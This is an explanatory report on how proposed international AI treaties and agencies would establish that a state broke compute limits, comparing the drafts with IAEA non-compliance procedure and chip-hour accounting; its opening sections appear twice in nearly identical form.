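# How proposed AI treaties and international AI agencies would decide that a state has broken the rules

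## What does it mean to find that a state has broken an AI treaty, and which proposals say how?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how capable an artificial intelligence anyone may build, or to supervise the building of the most capable systems internationally. No such treaty is in force, but since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have published full draft treaties and plans for an agency to run one. Many of them fear that developers will create artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. The drafters borrow mostly from arms control. Their usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the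 Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Three jobs, and who can hold them

When members of an AI treaty suspect a state of cheating, someone will have to do three jobs. Fact-finding means collecting and checking evidence about what the state did. Judgment means deciding whether those actions broke the treaty. A finding of non-compliance is a decision, by a body with the authority to judge, that a state has broken an obligation. Response covers whatever follows the finding, from technical help or a reprimand to sanctions or force.

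Several kinds of body can hold these jobs. A secretariat is a treaty's permanent technical staff, including inspectors, led by a director-general. An executive council is a small group of member states that makes decisions between full meetings (the IAEA calls this its Board of Governors). The conference of the parties brings together every state that has joined. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with all three, using the OPCW's names for them. This report calls it "the ISIA draft". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, instead proposes a coalition with a council and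 a technical body but no standing conference. This report calls it "the coalition draft". Individual states matter under either design because they keep their own satellites and signals interception (in treaty language, national technical means), trade policy and armed forces.

In an invented example, a treaty bans training AI models above a certain size. Inspectors from the treaty's secretariat visit a declared data centre in a member state, Arland. They notice that a hall of 4,000 AI chips drew close to full power for three weeks in March, although the operator's log recorded it as nearly idle. They report this, and the director-general passes the report to the executive council. Arland says that it was running a weather model and that a contractor kept the log badly. The council decides, by eleven votes to four, that Arland trained a prohibited model. Two chip-exporting states then stop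 their shipments to Arland, a third state proposes sanctions at the United Nations, and the other states do nothing.

The inspectors in this story could not convict Arland, because they had only a mismatch between a power meter and a log, and a power meter cannot show what the chips were computing. To find a breach, someone must also decide how strong the evidence has to be, whether gaps in it count against Arland, and what the ban covers. Inspectors also need to return the next year, and states would probably give them less access if the secretariat convicted states on its own authority. Leaving the verdict to a council has a different drawback, because its members are governments, and the four votes in Arland's favour may have had nothing to do with the evidence.

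The vote also did not stop anything by itself. It affected Arland only because two exporters chose to act, and even a forceful response can fail. The notes to the ISIA draft cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but the programme continued.

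Separating fact-finding, judgment and response also takes time, so some drafts don't require it in an emergency. The ISIA draft and the coalition draft both let a single state act on credible evidence before any council has ruled, which means one government could do all three.

### Why most drafts count arithmetic

A judge needs a line that the state did or did not cross. Most drafts draw it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps that go into training a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over and over until its output improves, and the size of a run follows from the hardware and the time:

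$$\text{FLOP} = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the share of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. The coalition draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after an NVIDIA chip that performs about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If Arland's 4,000 chips were H100s running at 40% of peak speed for three weeks, they could have performed roughly $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

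That would be almost three times the limit in the coalition draft, which prohibits training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses the same upper limit but sets the lower threshold, above which governments must regulate developers, at $10^{21}$. These limits are low compared with existing training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed $10^{24}$ by the middle of that year.

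Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they use the number of training operations as a stand-in. A number also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities", and arms control has a precedent in the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The best argument for limiting compute is that inspectors can look for the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition draft points out that most of them come from one designer (NVIDIA) and one manufacturer (TSMC), using machines that only ASML makes.

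They do not have to look for every chip, either. The coalition draft requires states to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. A small hidden cluster could in principle break the ban, but only slowly, since 16 H100s at full speed need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$.

The compute line also means the judge does not have to establish the developer's motive, because both MIRI drafts treat any unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

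There are real weaknesses, though, and several of them would land on the judge's desk:

- The line goes stale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. The drafters therefore allow for lower thresholds later, and whoever may move the number also changes what counts as a breach.
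- The drafts do not count the same thing. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas the coalition draft uses 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. Developers commonly train at 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, Miotti's definition would let a state claim that such a run contained almost no countable operations. He can hardly have meant that, but somebody would have to rule on it.
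- Large data centres are fast. Ten thousand H100s at half their peak speed pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in under two and a half days, and both MIRI drafts give an accused state five days to explain itself.
- Training is not the only source of ability. Developers also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, and a cap on training does not touch this. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of the shift in 2025 and warned that their plan would weaken if states put off acting.

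### The proposals and their legal standing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* surveys several proposals that are not bans, including Haydn Belfield's 2025 plan for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modeled on the NPT.

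## What does it mean to find that a state has broken an AI treaty, and which proposals say how?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how capable an artificial intelligence anyone may build, or to place the development of the most capable systems under international supervision. No such treaty is in force, but since 2023 researchers and campaign groups have published full drafts of one and blueprints for an agency to run it. Many of them fear that developers will create artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. The drafters borrow mostly from arms control. Their usual models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW),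 which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Three jobs, and who can hold them

When members of an AI treaty suspect another member of cheating, someone has to do three jobs: fact-finding, judgment and response. Fact-finding means collecting and checking evidence about what the state did. Judgment means deciding whether those actions broke the treaty. A finding of non-compliance is a decision, by a body with the authority to judge, that a state has broken an obligation. Response covers whatever follows the finding, from technical help or a reprimand to sanctions or force.

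Several kinds of body can hold these jobs. A secretariat is a treaty's permanent technical staff, including inspectors, under a director-general. An executive council is a small group of member states that makes decisions between full meetings (the IAEA calls its version the Board of Governors). The conference of the parties brings together every state that has joined. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the "ISIA draft" below), from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has all three bodies, with names taken from the OPCW, and together they would form an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's own governance team, instead proposes a coalition,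 led at first by the United States and China, with a council and a technical body but no standing conference. Individual states matter under either draft because they keep their own satellites and signals interception (in treaty language, national technical means), trade policy and armed forces.

Suppose a treaty bans training AI models above a certain size. Inspectors from the treaty's secretariat visit a declared data centre in a member state, Arland. They notice that a hall of 4,000 AI chips drew close to full power for three weeks in March, although the operator's log records the hall as nearly idle. They record this, and the director-general passes the record to the executive council. Arland says that it was running a weather model and that a contractor kept the log badly. The council votes eleven to four that Arland trained a prohibited model. Two chip-exporting states then stop their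 shipments, a third proposes sanctions at the United Nations, and the others do nothing.

The inspectors in this story could not establish a breach by themselves. They had found a mismatch between a power meter and a log, but a power meter cannot show what the chips were computing. Someone still had to decide how strong the evidence must be, whether gaps in it count against Arland, and what the wording of the ban covers. Inspectors also need to return the next year, and states would probably give them less access if the secretariat convicted states on its own authority. A council can decide instead, but its members are governments, and the four votes in Arland's favour may have had nothing to do with the evidence.

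The vote also did not stop anything by itself. It affected Arland only because two exporters chose to act, and even a forceful response can fail. The notes to the ISIA draft cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and tested a device in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea continued its nuclear programme.

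Separating fact-finding, judgment and response also takes time, and some drafters are unwilling to wait in an emergency. Both MIRI drafts let a single state act on credible evidence before any council has ruled, so one government could do all three.

### Why most drafts count arithmetic

A judge needs a line that the state did or did not cross. Most drafts draw it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps that go into training a model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over and over until its output improves, and the size of a run follows from the hardware and the time:

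$$\text{FLOP} = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ the peak speed of each, $u$ the share of that speed the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. The MIRI drafts measure hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If Arland's 4,000 chips were H100s working at 40% of peak for three weeks, they could have performed roughly $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

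That would be almost three times the limit in the coalition draft, which prohibits training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same upper limit and requires governments to regulate developers above $10^{21}$. These limits are low by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed $10^{24}$ by the middle of that year.

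Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute, the number of operations in training, as a stand-in. A number is also harder to dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities", and arms control has a precedent in the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The best argument for limiting compute is that inspectors can look for the chips it requires. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and MIRI's *Summary* of the coalition draft notes that most AI chips come from one designer (NVIDIA) and one manufacturer (TSMC), using machines that only ASML makes.

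The coalition draft requires states to put any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility, so it is not necessary to find every chip. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about two years to reach $10^{24}$, so a small hidden cluster could in principle break the ban, but only slowly.

Under both MIRI drafts, unauthorised development that exceeds the training compute limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This also means that the judge does not have to establish motive.

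There are real weaknesses, though, and a judge would have to live with them:

- The line goes stale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. The drafters therefore allow for lower thresholds later, and whoever may move the number also changes what counts as a breach.
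- The drafts do not count the same thing. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, whereas the coalition draft uses 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher. Developers commonly train at 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, Miotti's definition would let a state claim that such a run contained almost no countable operations. He can hardly have meant that, but somebody would have to rule on it.
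- Large data centres are fast. Ten thousand H100s at half their peak speed pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in under two and a half days, and both MIRI drafts give an accused state five days to explain itself.
- Training is not the only source of ability. Developers also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers, which a cap on training does not touch. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of this shift in 2025 and warned that the technical situation could deteriorate if states put off acting.

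### The proposals and their legal standing

Other proposals offer alternatives or additions to a ban. The survey of international proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes Haydn Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. It also includes a "pause button" for computing from Ramiah and colleagues (2025), which relies on FLOP caps, licences and registries for chips. Trager and colleagues (2023) propose that an agency certify whole countries and that other states restrict trade with those that fail. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose concentrating frontier development in one joint project, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with a moratorium for everyone else. These four proposals describe institutions but do not draft treaty clauses, so the table only outlines their division of labour.

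| Proposal | Type | Who finds facts | Who judges | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 (coalition draft) | Halt | States' own intelligence and inspectors, coordinated by a technical body | Executive council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | The council orders limits or calls for sanctions; any party may take protective action, up to force |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 (ISIA draft) | Halt | Technical secretariat, with intelligence from states | Executive council of 15 states, by majority | As in the coalition draft |
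| Miotti, 2023 | Cap | Each state, which reports suspicions to the UN Security Council | No one | Each state at home, until later talks create an agency |
| Belfield, 2025 | Monitoring agency | The agency, as at the IAEA | The agency, as at the IAEA | States, through the chip agreement |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Certification body | The agency | The agency, by granting or refusing a certificate | Other states, through trade |
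| Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023 | Joint project | The consortium, as overseer of the moratorium | The consortium, as overseer | Member states |
| Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Hardware regime | Chip registries | Whoever issues the licences | The chips, when a licence lapses |

A further type, the framework convention, sets out principles and leaves parties to carry them out through their own laws. It has no row in the table because states have already signed its best-known example, the Council of Europe's.

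Miotti's treaty is the clearest example of a proposal with no body to decide whether a state has broken the rules. A state that suspects dangerous development reports it to the Security Council, and states that disagree about how the treaty applies negotiate. The parties promise to hold talks in good faith on creating an agency to verify and enforce the rules. Until those talks succeed, two governments could accuse each other for years with no treaty body entitled to settle which was right. The hardware regime also lacks such a body, though less obviously. Somebody decides whether to renew a chip's licence, but withholding a licence is not the same as finding that a state broke its commitments. Much the same is true of refusing a certificate.

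All the proposals in the table are research or advocacy texts, and no state has adopted one. The commentary to the ISIA draft describes it as an illustration by people who are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement lacks political will. MIRI argues that political will often appears only after a crisis or a near miss, and outlines a gradual start, with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The technology is also behind. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the international proposals in its survey depend on tools, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, that do not yet exist in a form that governments could rely on.

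There is little binding international law on AI. The inventory of international AI instruments in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one binding instrument, the Council of Europe convention, a treaty of human-rights principles that takes effect for a state on ratification. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The other instruments in the inventory are soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that many official talks in 2025 were still about terminology and key concerns. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI that year, but its reports will not prescribe policy. The United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised global governance of AI.

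In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution for frontier AI, as reported in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and the statement is not binding. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a system crosses a capability threshold. Verification would establish facts, and a meeting of governments might lead to a response, but the proposal as reported gives nobody the job of deciding that a state has broken the rules. In another recent proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

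## How does the IAEA reach a finding of non-compliance, and what do AI agency proposals copy from it?

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, has the authority to decide that a state has broken its commitments. Many AI proposals include no body with this authority. The Board has used it only a handful of times since the 1950s. Most of the commitments are in safeguards agreements, which set out the record-keeping rules and inspections that let the Agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The NPT requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

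### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure. A former head of the Agency's safeguards department, Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides it into five steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
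4. The Board calls on the state to put matters right at once.
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time, and the Statute sets no deadline for the fifth. A finding needs a simple majority of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of the Board must be present. No Board member has a veto, so a single powerful ally cannot block a finding against an accused government. However, any of the Security Council's five permanent members, which include Russia and China, can still veto sanctions.

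The Agency's own penalties are weak, because a state that receives no nuclear assistance from it has little to lose. If a state fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator. These penalties date from 1956, when the drafters expected the Agency to hand out nuclear material itself.

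The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the NPT, gives the Board a second ground for action. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act when inspections leave the Agency "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to believe that the state diverted anything, so an unexplained gap in the accounts or a building that inspectors cannot enter might be enough.

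Paragraph 19 is easier to satisfy than Article XII.C, but it gives the state some protection. The Board must consider how much assurance inspections have already provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance. Under paragraph 19 the Board "may" report the matter to the Security Council, whereas Article XII.C uses "shall", which New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* reads as a duty. However, a state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes disputes about a paragraph 19 finding.

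Before making any finding, the Board can also declare under paragraph 18 that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" and demand that the state take it without delay. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the Agency must notify the Security Council of any question that falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

### The finding against Iran in June 2025

The Board used nearly all of these procedures on Iran. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, and from 2019 they pressed for an explanation. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate. In May 2025 the Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. He could not tell whether the material had been used up, had been mixed into declared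 stock, or was still outside safeguards.

On 12 June 2025 the Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance, according to UN Geneva (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso were the three against, as the Kyabram Free Press reported. The text of the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contains three separate findings:

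- Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C.
- The Agency was not able to verify that there had been no diversion, which is the paragraph 19 ground.
- The Director General's inability to give assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, which is the Article III.B.4 ground.

The Board found Iran in breach for failing to cooperate and explain, which is much easier to establish than what happened to uranium twenty years earlier. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, or even that it had diverted material.

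The Board also put off the fifth step, the report to the Security Council, and left its timing and content for later. The report took a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, and the Board adopted it on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, and one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. Between the finding and the report, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Board also passed another resolution in November 2025, and Iran then cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

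Iran says that its opponents attack its facilities, disrupt the inspections, and then use the disruption as a pretext for resolutions against it. This objection does not apply to the June 2025 finding, which the Board made a day before the bombing began and based on years of earlier conduct. It has more force for the period since, because the IAEA itself decided to withdraw its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety (IAEA 2026), though Iran has also kept them out of the damaged sites. By 13 November 2026 the Director General still could not verify that there had been no diversion, according to the text of his report in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Tabnak adds that this is not proof of diversion.

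Paragraph 19 applies no matter why the Agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has not been diverted. If an AI treaty copied it word for word, a state could face a finding after someone else bombed or hacked its data centre, because inspectors could no longer check what the machines had done. The state's main protection would be the "reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, but it might have no evidence left to offer.

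### When the Board declines to find a breach

VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year. The table leaves out Romania's 1992 case and adds Iran's second case and two cases in which the Board made no finding.

| Case | What the state did | Board's decision | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Ran a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War | Non-compliance | Yes |
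| North Korea, 1993 | Refused access to two suspected sites | Non-compliance, and unable to verify | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Admitted to a secret weapons programme | Non-compliance | Yes, "for information purposes only" |
| South Korea, 2004 | Enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments | No finding | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Failed to declare uranium, thorium and experiments with both | No finding | No |
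| Iran, 2005 | Concealed many aspects of its programme | Non-compliance | Yes, in February 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Built an undeclared reactor, which Israel had destroyed in 2007 | Non-compliance | Yes |
| Iran, 2025 | Failed to explain uranium at undeclared sites | Non-compliance, and unable to verify | Yes, in September 2026 |

South Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the others. The Director General called its failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but he did not describe them as a breach of its obligation to comply, the phrase he had used about Iran and Libya. The Board adopted no resolution. It endorsed a summary in which its chair noted that the quantities were small, that South Korea was cooperating, and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. South Korea had also reported the experiments itself, while preparing a declaration under the Additional Protocol,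 a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

Goldschmidt thinks politics played a dominant role in the Board's handling of South Korea. The Board had not yet ruled on Iran's much more serious violations, and South Korea was taking part in the talks over North Korea's weapons. He also points to early South Korean actions that could be seen as attempts at concealment. In his view, the undeclared work, which went on for years and included sensitive activities, was clearly non-compliance.

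Egypt then benefited from the South Korean precedent. It had failed to declare 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in making nuclear fuel), along with fuel rods and other material, and its scientists had done undeclared irradiation experiments between 1990 and 2003. Egypt blamed a lack of clarity about its obligations. Some of the research had appeared in scientific journals, which seems to have counted in its favour. Goldschmidt objects that, by that logic, a state could excuse any secret experiment by publishing something about it. Iran's undeclared experiments had used more of the same compound, about 400 kilograms, which the Board had not treated as trivial.

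Iran exploited these inconsistencies by arguing that its referral in 2006 had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance" in their reports. They had not used the word about Libya either, and the Board had still found Libya in breach. An AI council would face the same difficulty after its first lenient decision, since the next accused state would cite that decision in its own defense.

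Discretion can be defended, though. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers the procedure robust because the Agency can seek clarification at several stages before it reports a concern to the Board. A state may also be more willing to disclose what its scientists did if disclosure does not automatically send the case to the Security Council. South Korea cooperated fully, and in its report for 2007 the Secretariat concluded that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In 2003 the Board held back on Iran mainly because Iran had just agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. In return, Britain, France and Germany had in effect offered to keep the case away from the Security Council. But in the summer of 2004 Iran gave notice that it would resume enrichment-related work.

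Goldschmidt's best answer is Libya, which the Board found in non-compliance but praised for its cooperation and reported to the Security Council for information only. Within months the United States stopped applying one sanctions law to Libya, and in 2008 Libya took a seat on the Council. The Board could therefore have recorded South Korea's breach truthfully and still treated it leniently. This argument is persuasive for states that admit their breaches, but it would have been less useful in the 2003 negotiations with Iran, where the referral itself was the bargaining chip.

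Goldschmidt proposes that any report by the Secretariat on a single state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the Secretariat explicitly states otherwise. The Board could still decline to make a finding, but it could no longer claim that nobody had reported a breach. One objection is that the Secretariat would then play down serious problems by putting them in its annual report. Goldschmidt doubts that staff would take the risk, because a problem they had played down might later turn out to be a secret programme. He may be right about the staff, but the Director General has a lot of latitude. The Board's rules require him to raise urgently any fact that may call for its intervention, but the Carnegie Endowment (2011) interprets them as leaving him largely free to decide what to report.

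In practice, people have made choices at almost every step toward an IAEA finding of non-compliance, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory.

### What the AI proposals copy

Politicians and researchers have repeatedly compared proposed AI agencies to the IAEA, but often they want its inspectors or its standards and do not mention its Board. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organisation that would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. Monitoring would establish facts, but it does not determine who would judge a state that fell short, and governments would still decide how to respond.

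Simon Chesterman's 2021 proposal is more ambitious. His hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would coordinate national regulation and enforce global "red lines". Enforcing them would involve all three jobs, so besides a general power to enforce, the agency would need reporting rules like those of Article XII.C to specify which part of it does each job. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, compares the IAEA with four other security arrangements and draws lessons for AI on verification and enforcement. It offers design advice and does not assign any of the three jobs to a particular body.

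Haydn Belfield's plan is closer to a full copy, because it keeps the IAEA's power to judge as well as its inspectors.

The September 2026 appeal to UN members goes less far and gives nobody the job of judging compliance. Norway and Finland launched it, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The institution would "facilitate verification", which could mean anything from employing its own inspectors to hosting meetings where states share information. Article XII of the IAEA Statute, by contrast, gives inspectors on Agency projects access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the safeguards. The appeal also calls for joint reporting of serious security incidents.

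In October 2026 around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The body would also keep a registry of significant incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026). The registry would help with fact-finding, but it would mostly cover what went wrong at a developer. The published outline gives the body no role in judging states or responding to a breach.

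Any proposal that copied the Board would have to decide who sits on it. The Statute reserves ten seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Several of these have nuclear weapons, so the NPT does not require them to accept full safeguards, and they mostly judge other countries. In AI, the most advanced states are the ones inspectors would need to watch most closely. An AI board chosen the same way would include the United States and China even when it heard evidence about their own data centres, and Article VI of the Statute does not require a member to stand aside from its own case. Each would have only one vote and could lose, but both would keep their vetoes at the Security Council. The procedure would therefore be weakest against the two states that it is most important to constrain.

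Sharing evidence with a board of governments could also expose a state's secrets. The IAEA's staff may give the Board specific information about a state's facilities when the Agency's work requires it. In an AI agency, the governments receiving that information would include the accused state's main commercial and military competitors.

### What would an AI agency count?

The Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin considers an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, as he told Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Nuclear safeguards rely on being able to count something. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the stock much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

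$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals} - \text{closing stock}$$

Under the IAEA model agreement, the technical result of an inspection is the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for in each accounting area, with its margin of error. Inspections aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" in good time. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. If more than that is missing and measurement error can't explain it, the Director General has a measured shortfall to report to the Board.

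Chips are the obvious thing for an AI agency to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather follow chips through the supply chain than hunt for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The agency would also have to define which chips count. Nuclear rules have a similar cut-off. Most safeguards begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they do not apply to ore.

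If plutonium is missing from a store, that is itself a reason to suspect diversion. However, a state could spend three weeks training a prohibited model on chips that never leave their declared location. Counting chips therefore shows only how much computing a state could do, and the agency would also need to check what the chips were used for.

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run, inspectors verify as many entries as they can, and the data centre then has to show that the remaining time is too short for a violation. The balance would look like this:

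$$\text{unverified chip-hours} = (\text{chips} \times \text{hours}) - \text{verified chip-hours}$$

Arland's 4,000 H100s provide about 35 million chip-hours a year. A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the coalition draft, needs about 700,000 chip-hours if the chips work at 40% of their peak speed. That is 2% of the year's total, so inspectors who had verified 97% of the hall's work could still have missed a prohibited run. In a data centre with 100,000 of the same chips, the same run would use less than 0.1% of the year's chip-hours.

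Nuclear material accounting has a version of this problem too. In a plant that handled eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. Nuclear inspectors can weigh the plutonium again, but inspectors of AI computing would have to reconstruct past use from records, which may be unreliable.

The significant quantity for AI would also shrink. Physics sets the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so that amount changes little. But if the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, inspectors would need to account for all but about 0.7% of Arland's chip-hours a year later to rule out a model of the same ability. The Board can ask a state to return nuclear material, but a state that deleted a prohibited model would find it hard to prove that no copy remained, because models are easy to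 copy.

All this concerns declared chips, and the IAEA learned in Iraq that honest accounts of declared material are not enough. Until then, many people had assumed that the Agency could only verify what a state declared. In 1995 the Secretariat asked the Board to support also verifying that states had no undeclared activities. The United States, Australia and Japan agreed, but several members objected. Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013) recounts that Cuba's governor argued that safeguards agreements were meant to detect diversion.

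*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task for AI along the same line. Verifiers must check that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the IAEA's argument by writing both duties into the text from the start.

The "not able to verify" ground could be useful for AI because direct proof of a prohibited run may be rare. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make refusal itself a breach. But paragraph 19 works because the IAEA can normally verify the material it safeguards, so a failure to verify is a warning about that particular state. An AI agency's failure might instead reflect weak verification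 methods. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical methods for checking AI chips until research has advanced a good deal. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods need years of work, though they hope more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

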